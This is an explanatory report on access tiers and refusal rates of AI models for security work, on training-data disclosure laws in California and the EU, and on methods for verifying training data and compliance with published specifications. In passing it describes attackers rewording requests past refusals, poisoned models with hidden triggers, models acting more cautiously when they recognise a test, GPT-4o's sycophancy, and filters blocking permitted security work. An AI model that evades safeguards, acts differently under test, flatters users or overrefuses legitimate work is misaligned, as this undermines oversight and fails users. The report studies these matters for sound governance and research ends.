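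OpenAI's phrase "reduced refusals" does not specify which requests the model will stop refusing. TokenFeed's *OpenAI gives security researchers a model that actually hacks* offers some evidence from an older model. It reports that the standard GPT-5.5 refused to write working exploits for known flaws, the middle level of access provided an exploit with documentation, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also ran the attack against a test server. TokenFeed is a news aggregator, and OpenAI has since changed both its models and its tiers, so the researcher should not rely on getting the same answer today.

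OpenAI has also compared two newer models on an internal benchmark of requests about chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to Red users, completed 95% of the requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The benchmark does not give the odds for her particular request, but it suggests that an ordinary user should expect a refusal for serious exploit work.

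The rules would differ more if the server belonged to a client. OpenAI allows approved users to test systems with the owner's explicit permission. Anthropic requires separate approval for security work done for clients, even if the client has agreed to the test. Neither company's tier descriptions include a separate rule for exploits of patched flaws, although these are usually much less dangerous than exploits of unknown flaws.

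### Rules, reasons and enforcement

A developer can publish a rule without explaining it, or explain the rule without revealing its enforcement methods. Anthropic bans customers from exploiting systems without authorisation, and knowing the reasons for the ban helps them judge cases it does not mention. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* attributes the rules on computer compromise to the rapid progress of AI agents and the risk of malware and large-scale abuse. This explanation is too general to help with a borderline request.

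Anthropic gave a more useful reason in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it, and that someone who receives only a finished patch or security alert poses much less risk. A customer who read this in August could have predicted some of the rules that followed. Anthropic now accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

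Developers can also remove reasons they have published. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed reasons the company might turn an organisation away: its main business might not be defence, Anthropic might be unable to verify what it does, or a government might compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The current page has no such list, so an unsuccessful applicant who reads it would know less about the likely reason than one who read the page a few weeks earlier. OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec and a public changelog, which make such changes easier to notice.

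Developers disclose some parts of enforcement more readily than others. Anthropic publishes its penalties. It also tells members of its program that it retains their data by default and that people review automated alerts, but not how often the filters block legitimate work. OpenAI's figures of 95% and 1.5%, by contrast, describe results. They are probably more useful than the Cyber Abuse Policy to a security team choosing a model, and they do not expose the filters' thresholds.

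Developers in general have been slower to disclose how they enforce their rules than to disclose the rules themselves. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which three of ten leading developers disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited, and only one of those three disclosed how it enforced the rules. In a follow-up six months later, 12 of 14 developers disclosed permitted and prohibited behaviours, but only eight disclosed whether they enforced their policies. Few published a detailed specification. The survey also asked whether developers explain how their usage policy and their behaviour policy fit together. The researcher with the test server needs that explanation because Anthropic's usage policy allows her work but its filters may still block it.

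### Why developers withhold specifications

In an appendix to SpecEval, Ahmed and colleagues name liability as one possible reason. They cite a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who suggests that mandatory behaviour specifications would make it easier to hold developers liable. If a developer has published a rule that its model must not write ransomware, and the model writes some, a victim can compare the rule with what the model did. Without that rule, the victim would first have to establish what the developer intended. Avoiding liability is a poor reason for the public to accept a company's silence, even though the company's lawyers have good reason to prefer it.

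Publishing a specification also makes failures easier to see. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text, miss rare situations or teach something OpenAI did not intend. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Spec. Because the Spec was public, critics could show that the model had failed by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI counts this as an advantage of publishing, since users can tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice, but a company with less confidence in its models might see it as a disadvantage.

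Precise wording can also cause problems. One of OpenAI's rules required models to respond to emergencies with disclaimers and generic advice. When Ahmed and colleagues used AI models to judge compliance with that rule, those models gave lower scores to answers that explained how to perform CPR. Judges applying a badly worded rule about exploits could similarly penalise a model for helping someone test a patch. Outsiders can point out such a mistake only if they can read the rule.

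OpenAI keeps the exact training recipe for a behaviour out of its Model Spec because the recipe may change even if the intended behaviour doesn't. Developers probably also have commercial reasons to withhold details, since a grading rubric would show competitors how a company trains its models. They may also worry that attackers could exploit precise rules, though this seems more serious for detection thresholds than for general prohibitions.

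Vague rules also give developers discretion. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Exact admission criteria would make it harder to turn away an applicant who met them on paper but seemed suspicious. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the vetting process private, but a much weaker one for leaving "validation" undefined, because Anthropic could tell Defense Access users whether they may write a proof of concept without revealing a rubric, a threshold or how it vets them.

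## What does the law require, and what have developers published?

A developer can keep its behavioural guidelines private, but California and the European Union now require most companies that offer a generative model there to publish a summary of its training data. Lawmakers designed both rules mainly for copyright holders, privacy advocates and consumers. A company can therefore comply without revealing whether it trained its model on working exploits, and an exemption in California's law may cover the makers of specialised hacking models.

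### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification to one, publicly available to Californians. The duty applies to both free and paid systems released since January 2022.

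The summary must cover twelve topics. The table applies them to Harrier, the imaginary model for penetration testers, and gives answers its maker might post.

| Topic | A possible answer for Harrier |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public websites, a public exploit archive, competition write-ups, our own staff |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They teach the model to find and demonstrate security flaws |
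| Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | 1 to 10 million |
| Types of data points | Text, program code and practice tasks |
| Any data under copyright, trademark or patent | Yes |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | No |
| Any personal information | Yes, on some web pages |
| Any aggregate consumer information | No |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Yes, to remove duplicates and irrelevant pages |
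| Period of collection, and whether it continues | 2023 to the present |
| Dates of first use | March 2026 |
| Any use of synthetic data | Yes |

Only the answer about sources mentions exploits, and even there the developer might be allowed to write just "public code archives", because the law does not specify how precisely it must name a source. None of the topics covers overlap between training data and benchmarks, so a buyer would not learn that thirty of Harrier's practice challenges are also in its advertised test. The topic of cleaning could reveal more if a developer filtered its data for safety. A developer that deleted exploit code to make its model worse at hacking would have to disclose that purpose, but not how much it deleted or whether the filter worked.

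The law applies to people and organisations that build AI systems for public use or substantially modify them, with no minimum size and no general exemption for open weights, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Fine-tuning counts as substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does or how well it does it. Harrier's maker is therefore a developer, although it started from another company's model. But it has to describe only the data it used itself, so its customers would still know nothing about the data used to train the original model.

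The June 2024 version of the bill would have required developers to disclose sample values from their datasets, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). For an exploit archive, a sample value would presumably have been an exploit. The final law requires only the types of labels or the general characteristics of the data, which avoids disclosing exploits but makes every summary vaguer.

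The committee also recorded that industry groups including TechNet objected to the bill and wanted it to cover only high-risk systems. That narrower law might have dealt with hacking better, since lawmakers would have had to decide which abilities make a system risky. Under the current law, the same twelve topics apply whether or not a model can write exploits.

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) points to the state's Unfair Competition Law as a possible means of enforcement, and Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance.

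### Would a penetration-testing model be exempt?

AB 2013 exempts a system "whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity". It takes its definition of "security and integrity" from California's consumer privacy law. According to the Senate committee's summary, the definition covers the ability of networks to detect incidents that compromise personal information. It also covers the ability of businesses to detect security incidents, resist malicious or illegal actions, help prosecute those responsible and keep people physically safe. AB 2013 extends the definition beyond businesses to any developer or user.

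Software that only detects intrusions fits this definition easily, but Harrier is a harder case. Its maker could argue that companies hire penetration testers to help them resist real intruders, and that "help ensure" is broad enough to include finding flaws by exploiting them. An opponent could reply that the definition describes detecting and resisting attacks, whereas Harrier carries them out, and would work just as well on a server whose owner hadn't agreed to a test.

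The word "sole" is also hard to apply. If customers use Harrier to write ordinary software or enter hacking contests as well, it has more than one use, but the statute doesn't specify whether a system's purpose depends on the maker's intentions, its marketing or what customers do with it.

Harrier probably has a good claim to the exemption if its maker sells it only to vetted testing firms and forbids unauthorised work. The claim would be much weaker if the maker posted the same weights for anyone to download. A cautious company would publish a summary in either case, because the wording of the law alone does not settle whether the exemption applies.

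General models with hacking ability, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview, do not qualify for the exemption, because security is only one of their uses. The duty applies to systems that a developer makes "publicly available", so a company that supplies a restricted version of a general model only to approved organisations could argue that the duty does not cover that version. The company would still have to publish a summary for the general model, but that summary might omit any extra security training given to the restricted version.

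AB 2013 also exempts systems that a developer builds for national security, military or defence purposes and makes available only to a federal entity. A contractor that supplied a hacking model only to the US military would not have to publish a summary. It would lose this exemption if it also sold the model to a state police force or an allied government.

The security exemption fits the case for disclosure poorly, because makers of specialised models could probably say the most about their security data but also have the best argument for publishing nothing. Exempting only the riskiest details, rather than whole systems, would protect defenders' secrets while still requiring developers to publish the rest.

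### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. Institute for Law & AI commentary describes three constitutional objections: the law takes the company's trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, compels it to speak in violation of the First, and is too vague. xAI's request for an injunction called AB 2013 a regime that "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

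The trade-secret argument rests on the selection of data as much as on the data itself. Two companies that crawl the web can build different models because they choose and combine their sources differently. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in another case, xAI described its training process as "the secret sauce" behind its models' competitive edge. According to Popular AI, xAI also argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

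The free-speech argument depends mainly on how strictly a court should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California regards the summaries as "classic commercial speech". Courts apply a less strict test to laws regulating such speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label and stresses that developers need not hand over datasets, algorithms or source code.

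A recent precedent helps California. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to explain their prices. The court treated the explanations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than the test xAI prefers. xAI filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that its reasoning would let states demand almost any information about a product.

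Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. This lack of specifics seems to be the main weakness in the trade-secret claim. A company that can answer in ranges and general descriptions has a lot of room to protect its trade secrets, and California's lawyers say xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

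xAI's vagueness argument has more force. The law's list of topics is open-ended, so a developer cannot be sure that twelve general answers are enough. When the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI's account, which draws on Reuters. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and even a ruling for xAI at this stage would give it only temporary relief while the main case continues.

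Legal experts told Transformer (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*) that a broad ruling for xAI might undermine transparency requirements well beyond those for training data. A narrow ruling about trade secrets would do much less damage to laws that already let companies remove sensitive passages.

### The EU's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies often build on. Article 53 requires a provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The template covers all stages of training and has sections for public datasets, licensed data, scraped web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. Providers need to give amounts only in very broad bands. They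 must also describe how they handled illegal content and copyright holders' requests to opt out.

The most specific rule requires a provider to list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company scraped 2 million domains, it would have to list 200,000.

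A large exploit archive would probably be on that list, because most websites are small, but a personal blog with a few accounts of break-ins probably would not. A domain name also reveals little about what the provider took from the site. GitHub would appear as a single entry whether the provider had collected accounting software or malware. A provider that downloaded an exploit archive as a ready-made dataset might not have to name it, because the template requires names only for large public datasets. The template has no section for reinforcement learning practice tasks, so a provider could cover them with a brief general description.

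The Commission's guidelines also limit who must publish. A company that modifies another provider's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training Harrier on 4 billion tokens of web text would almost certainly fall far below that threshold if the original model had trained on trillions. The EU would then leave the duty to publish with the original provider, whereas California would count Harrier's maker as a developer.

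The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission began enforcing it a year later and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duty took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include Alibaba's first Qwen 3 models, released in April 2025, one of which was used to build RedSage. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not from this one. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it has no equivalent of California's exemption for security products.

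### Redaction under SB 53

California's other main transparency law, SB 53, concerns safety documents. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. Catastrophic risks include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

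SB 53 lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

For example, a company might explain in its framework that a filter blocks requests for exploits above a certain score, but redact the score because attackers could use it to adjust their requests. Readers would still know that the filter and threshold exist and why the number is missing. The rule's weakness is that the company makes the initial decision about what is too dangerous to publish, and outsiders have only the company's description to use in disputing it.

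SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training data, but its redaction rule would suit a law that did. Under such a law, the developer of a penetration-testing model could list its sources, withhold the name of a customer who had supplied data about a real break-in, and explain the omission. AB 2013 has no redaction rule, and instead protects sensitive information by allowing general answers and exempting some systems completely.

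### Do these laws require behavioural guidelines?

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish a full behaviour specification. AB 2013 covers only data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must give their acceptable-use policies to companies that build on their models, and to regulators on request. The EU's voluntary code of practice has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to describe to the EU's AI Office how they intend a model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse, but the public does not receive that description.

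SB 53 comes closest to requiring public disclosure. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model that includes its intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. A usage policy that bans unauthorised hacking would probably satisfy this. The researcher with a patched web server would learn that she may test her own machine, which she could already learn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The law would not require either company to say whether its model will write the exploit for her.

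A law requiring developers to publish their full behavioural guidelines might also face a harder constitutional test than AB 2013. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court treated those reports as more than commercial speech because they compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. Behavioural guidelines cover politics, sex and violence, which are much more controversial than a rule against writing ransomware. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to publish only their rules on cybersecurity.

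### What developers have published

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project led by Stanford researchers, is the broadest measure of what companies disclose in practice. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. A company earned a point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

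Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index. Wan and colleagues added new indicators, including some about how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The low scores on training data are harder to attribute to these changes. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and Orr (2026) still cited that result in October 2026, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. But the index does not specifically measure disclosure about hacking, so a company could improve its score without disclosing anything about it.

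The statements that companies published under AB 2013 are brief. According to Orr and Popular AI, OpenAI's statement covers public internet sources, data licensed from other companies, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI dates the start of collection to around 2018 and groups these sources across its systems, so readers cannot use the statement to compare the data behind a standard model with the data behind one that OpenAI offers to security teams. xAI, which is fighting the law, has published a statement that also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

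Anthropic had published its own statement by January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic's and Google's model documentation describes data in much the same way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) lists public web data, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and synthetic data. According to the card, Anthropic's crawler follows websites' instructions about what it may collect and avoids pages that require a login. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) lists similar sources and mentions reinforcement-learning data for multi-step reasoning and problem-solving, which could include hacking challenges or consist entirely of mathematics.

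None of these descriptions would let a customer estimate how much security material a model learned from, or tell whether its training included practice at breaking into networks. MiST, Primus and RedSage, by contrast, give sources and amounts for their security data. These are research projects with less to lose from disclosure, but they show that a developer can describe security data in detail without publishing the exploits.

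Compliance with the EU rule started slowly. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the five summaries they could find. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which received top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. In March 2026 they found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had included a paragraph or two about data in other documents, but Blankvoort and colleagues considered this far short of what the law requires.

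They suspect that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. They also argue that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. This is convincing about the work involved, but less so about the risks of disclosure. A developer that has already opened its data reveals little more by summarising it, whereas a closed developer may reveal a source to its competitors or to someone with grounds to sue.

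Orr doubts that longer lists would solve the problem. A list shows what a company included but not why, and he thinks companies make a messy series of decisions look orderly when they document a dataset afterwards. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders do not know what determines which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that the collection order can favour older, well-linked English-language sites.

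His criticism applies to security data too. If Harrier's maker disclosed 1,200 practice challenges, a reader would still not know whether anyone had proposed leaving out the attacks on hospital systems, or why the company had kept them. Those reasons could reveal more about the company's judgement than the number could. But Orr is mainly concerned with bias, copyright and people's ability to contest how companies use their data. A buyer or official assessing a hacking model often needs simpler facts first, such as whether it trained on working exploits. An honest source list can provide those facts without explaining the company's reasoning.

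### Why companies stay silent about data

Competition is the reason companies give most openly for withholding details of their training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose how it constructed the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The Senate committee's analysis quotes this explanation and a newspaper column that dismissed such fears as a way to avoid awkward questions. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that disclosure could reveal important business information and strategies, even when a company states that its datasets are protected intellectual property.

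Orr concludes that copyright litigation has also encouraged companies to stay opaque. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic's liability therefore depended on where it got the books, and data sources are first on AB 2013's list of topics that developers must disclose.

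The law on training itself is also unsettled. Authors suing Meta lost a ruling on fair use and asked permission to appeal, pointing to conflicting decisions by other judges, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports. In another copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the chance it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A company being sued over its training data has good reason not to publish a fuller list.

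Fear of liability may even discourage companies from keeping records. The Senate committee's analysis cites a 2023 finding that many companies do not document their training data internally because they fear finding personal information or copyrighted material that they took without consent. A disclosure law can't recover details that nobody recorded, but it gives companies a reason to keep better records of new data.

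These motives apply unevenly to security material. Vulnerability records are public and meant to circulate widely, so a developer takes little legal risk by naming them. Tutorials and competition write-ups are often copyrighted, so RedSage's public release may omit some of them. Practice challenges that a company writes itself raise almost no copyright problem, but they may be the material it most wants to hide from competitors, especially if they made its model good at hacking. AB 2013 lets the company describe them as "practice tasks", and the EU's template requires little more.

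## Can outsiders check that a disclosure is true?

Suppose Harrier's maker publishes the model's weights, its training data and the code that trained it. A buyer can read the data and run the model, but cannot confirm that this data produced this model. For example, the company might also have trained Harrier on 5,000 stolen exploits and left them out of the release. Behavioural guidelines are easier to check, because anyone with access to a model can compare its answers with its developer's rules. However, a good result is weaker evidence than it seems.

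### Why published data cannot be tied to a published model

When open-source software has a reproducible build, outsiders can check that the published program was built from the published, human-readable source code. They build the program again from that code and compare their copy with the developer's bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues argue that outsiders have no practical equivalent for large language models.

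One obstacle is that training rarely gives exactly the same result twice. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, computers round after nearly every calculation, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice ends with 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real rounding errors are much smaller, but every training step builds on the one before. Two runs on the same data therefore end with different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence that the developer lied.

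Repeating every training run to check disclosures would also take too much computing power. A government would need as much as all AI developers combined, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023).

A buyer cannot find the answer by inspection either. Nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights, the way a programmer can work out roughly what a program will do by reading its source code. The training data of a leading model is too large to inspect in depth, and deliberately planted material is even harder to find.

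Some people argue that developers who disclose will be honest anyway, because someone might catch a lie. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this works when detection is unlikely. They are probably right about small omissions, such as a few thousand missing files. A large deception is riskier for the developer, since employees can reveal it and courts can demand evidence that the public never sees.

### Four ways to link data to a model

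*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed using records from a training run to check how a model was trained, partly to settle disputes over stolen models. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, and records which data it used between them. A checker picks some intervals, repeats the training from each starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint at the end. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies the method to checking that a developer used no other dataset. For this use, the checker must also test that the initial weights were random, because the developer could have trained the model on private data before the records begin.

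Repeated training is inexact, so the checker has to accept small differences, and later researchers found ways to forge the records. Choi and colleagues therefore added several defences. They calculate the initial weights and the order of the data from the dataset, so changing a single bit of data produces a completely different order. They also found that memorisation of a text is strongest just after a model trains on it. A checker can test for this pattern at every checkpoint with 1% of the data, which takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and they found the same pattern in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

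Choi and colleagues also simulated a developer that secretly added data to one stretch of training. The memory test missed the addition, because a checker cannot test for documents it doesn't know about. Repeating that stretch of training exposed it, even when the secret data was only 5% extra and came from the code-hosting site GitHub. But the checker has to repeat the right stretch, and the method can miss a modest amount of data added in a few places. Harrier's 5,000 stolen exploits could be that kind of addition. The checker also needs the developer's data, weights and code, so the public would have to trust the checker's report.

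Verifiable training lets a checker repeat a training run and get exactly the same result, so the checker doesn't have to accept small differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) controlled the rounding so that three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for models of up to 117 million parameters. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, have since used the approach to train OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model, on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of every sum, every random choice and every batch of data, so a training step that ran on 48 powerful chips gives exactly the same result on one ordinary computer.

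At each step they also recorded a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the model changes. An auditor can repeat a step and compare the resulting fingerprint with the recorded one. No single ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to share its 80,957 steps. If Harrier's maker had trained this way, an auditor who repeated a step that used the stolen exploits would get a fingerprint that didn't match the recorded one.

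This is the most convincing demonstration so far, but training ran at about a fifth of the normal speed. Partly for that reason, the researchers used a tenth as much text as the makers of a comparable model, and that model scored higher on most benchmarks. Users must also trust that auditors have repeated enough training steps and that Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library works as described. Public auditing requires the developer to publish the weights, which Happe and colleagues advise against for models that can hack.

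A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could let a developer keep both data and weights secret. The developer first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that fix the data and weights without revealing them, and then proves that training on that data produced those weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, ZkAudit, that adds a second stage in which auditors request calculations on the hidden data and weights. Harrier's maker might then prove that its data contains no benchmark challenges without showing anyone the data.

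The difficulty is that these proofs take a long time to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took would require more than two years, even ignoring OPEN-1B's larger size. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports proofs of full training only for networks with tens of millions of parameters. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, researchers have proved a single step of a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation, and that proof took about 250 seconds.

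Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training a leading model about 500,000 times more expensive. They propose proving only a random sample of the calculations and having an auditor's device record the traffic between machines, which they estimate would add less than 10% to the cost of training. They list thirteen unsolved problems and estimate that a working prototype is about three years away. Even with a perfect proof, users would still have to trust that the company serves the model it committed to, and that auditors asked the right questions about data they cannot see.

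Attested training relies on hardware instead. Zingg and colleagues describe how a developer runs its training code inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the developer cannot secretly change. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the code, and the code adds fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it produced. The hardware signs a report of these fingerprints with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Anyone who has the published code, data and weights can compare them with the signed report.

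Attested training has so far worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits that newer chips may remove. With it, users don't have to trust the developer's account of the training run, but they must trust the chipmaker and trust that the chip resists tampering. Specialised security models may be among the first models for which it is practical, because their makers usually fine-tune an existing model, though the signed report would not cover that model's original training.

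Reinforcement learning, in which a model may have practised hacking, remains a serious gap in verification. Choi and colleagues' method does not apply to it because the developer doesn't know the data in advance. OPEN-1B covers only pre-training, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work.

### What outsiders can check today

When a developer releases its training data, anyone can search it for test questions, so a buyer could find the thirty challenges that Harrier practised on. Finding them would be convincing even without proof that Harrier was trained on the released data, because the company has no reason to plant evidence against itself. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the company could have deleted the challenges before publishing.

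For the same reason, an admission is usually easier to believe than a denial. A maker of hacking models might still exaggerate how many exploits it used in training, because customers may see them as a selling point. Choi and colleagues' memory test can help detect this. In their experiments, it could distinguish a model trained on all the claimed data from one whose developer had skipped even a small part, but the checker needs the checkpoints saved during training.

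With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests and study the answers. They can repeat a published benchmark, but they can't tell whether a high score comes from skill or from training on the test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests membership inference, which uses a model's output to estimate whether a particular document was in its training data. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that this method is usually weak on large general models and stronger on fine-tuned ones. It might therefore reveal something about Harrier's exploit archive, but probably very little about GPT-6.2 Astra's web text.

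A company can also replace a closed model without telling its customers, though changes in the pattern of the model's answers sometimes reveal the switch. Customers who run downloaded weights don't have this problem.

Microsoft AI (2026) makes claims about its model MAI-Thinking-1 that vary in how easily an outsider could test them. A customer can use a long document to test the claim that the model handles up to 256,000 tokens at once. But a customer without the training data has to take the company's word that it used no open-source datasets in pre-training and no text it had generated with language models. The company also says it tries to remove AI-generated text from the material it collects. Even someone with all the data would struggle to check how well this worked, because AI-generated text can look like human writing.

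An evaluator working inside the company could compare these statements with internal records. But Zingg and colleagues warn that even a regulator with full access might inspect data that the developer never used, because the regulator would also struggle to connect data to weights. Government approval could then give people more confidence than the audit justified.

### Do models follow their published guidelines?

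In SpecEval, Ahmed and colleagues tested a modest requirement, that a model should follow its own developer's rules at least when the developer's own model is the judge. They divided the specifications into individual statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google. They used GPT-4.1 to generate test situations and matching prompts for each statement, kept 20 prompts per statement (2,360 in total), and checked a small sample by hand. They then collected answers from 16 models and had AI judges mark each answer as compliant or not.

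When each company's models judged their own answers against its rules, Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The rates were similar when averaged across judges from all three companies, which suggests that models didn't rate their own answers much more favourably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 84%. GPT-4.1 scored 79% overall, but did worse on rules about political manipulation and about advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law.

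Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers, so a score of 84% does not mean that the model breaks its rules in 16% of ordinary conversations. Some failures reflect badly worded rules, as with the answers that explained CPR. Google's low score is especially hard to interpret, because Google wrote those rules for Sparrow, not for the Gemini models in the test. The results are also out of date, because Anthropic has replaced the 2023 constitution that the researchers used, and every company in the study has released much stronger models.

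The method is probably more useful now than the scores. Someone assessing a hacking model could write pairs of requests that differ only in authorisation, such as a request to test the user's own patched server and one to test a stranger's. The results would show how often the model wrongly helps and how often it wrongly refuses, and a security team needs to know both.

A model that passes could still behave differently in use. Ahmed and colleagues published their prompts, so a developer could train a later model on them. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues propose that the developer commit to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the questions. The developer then returns the model's score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it.

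Proving how a model processed a text takes much less computation than proving how the model learned. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds to prove the main operations on a text of 512 tokens. They suggest using the method to measure how strongly a model favours refusing harmful requests. A proof of that score would reveal nothing about the training data and would not cover the filters that a company runs outside the model.

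Short test questions also don't reflect how people use hacking agents. A long attack, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's simulated network, can consist of many steps that each look harmless. Attackers, unlike most testers, keep rewording a request until it works. An ordinary test is unlikely to contain the phrase that triggers a poisoned model. A model that recognises a test might also be more cautious than it would be with a customer.

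### Which claims rest on trust?

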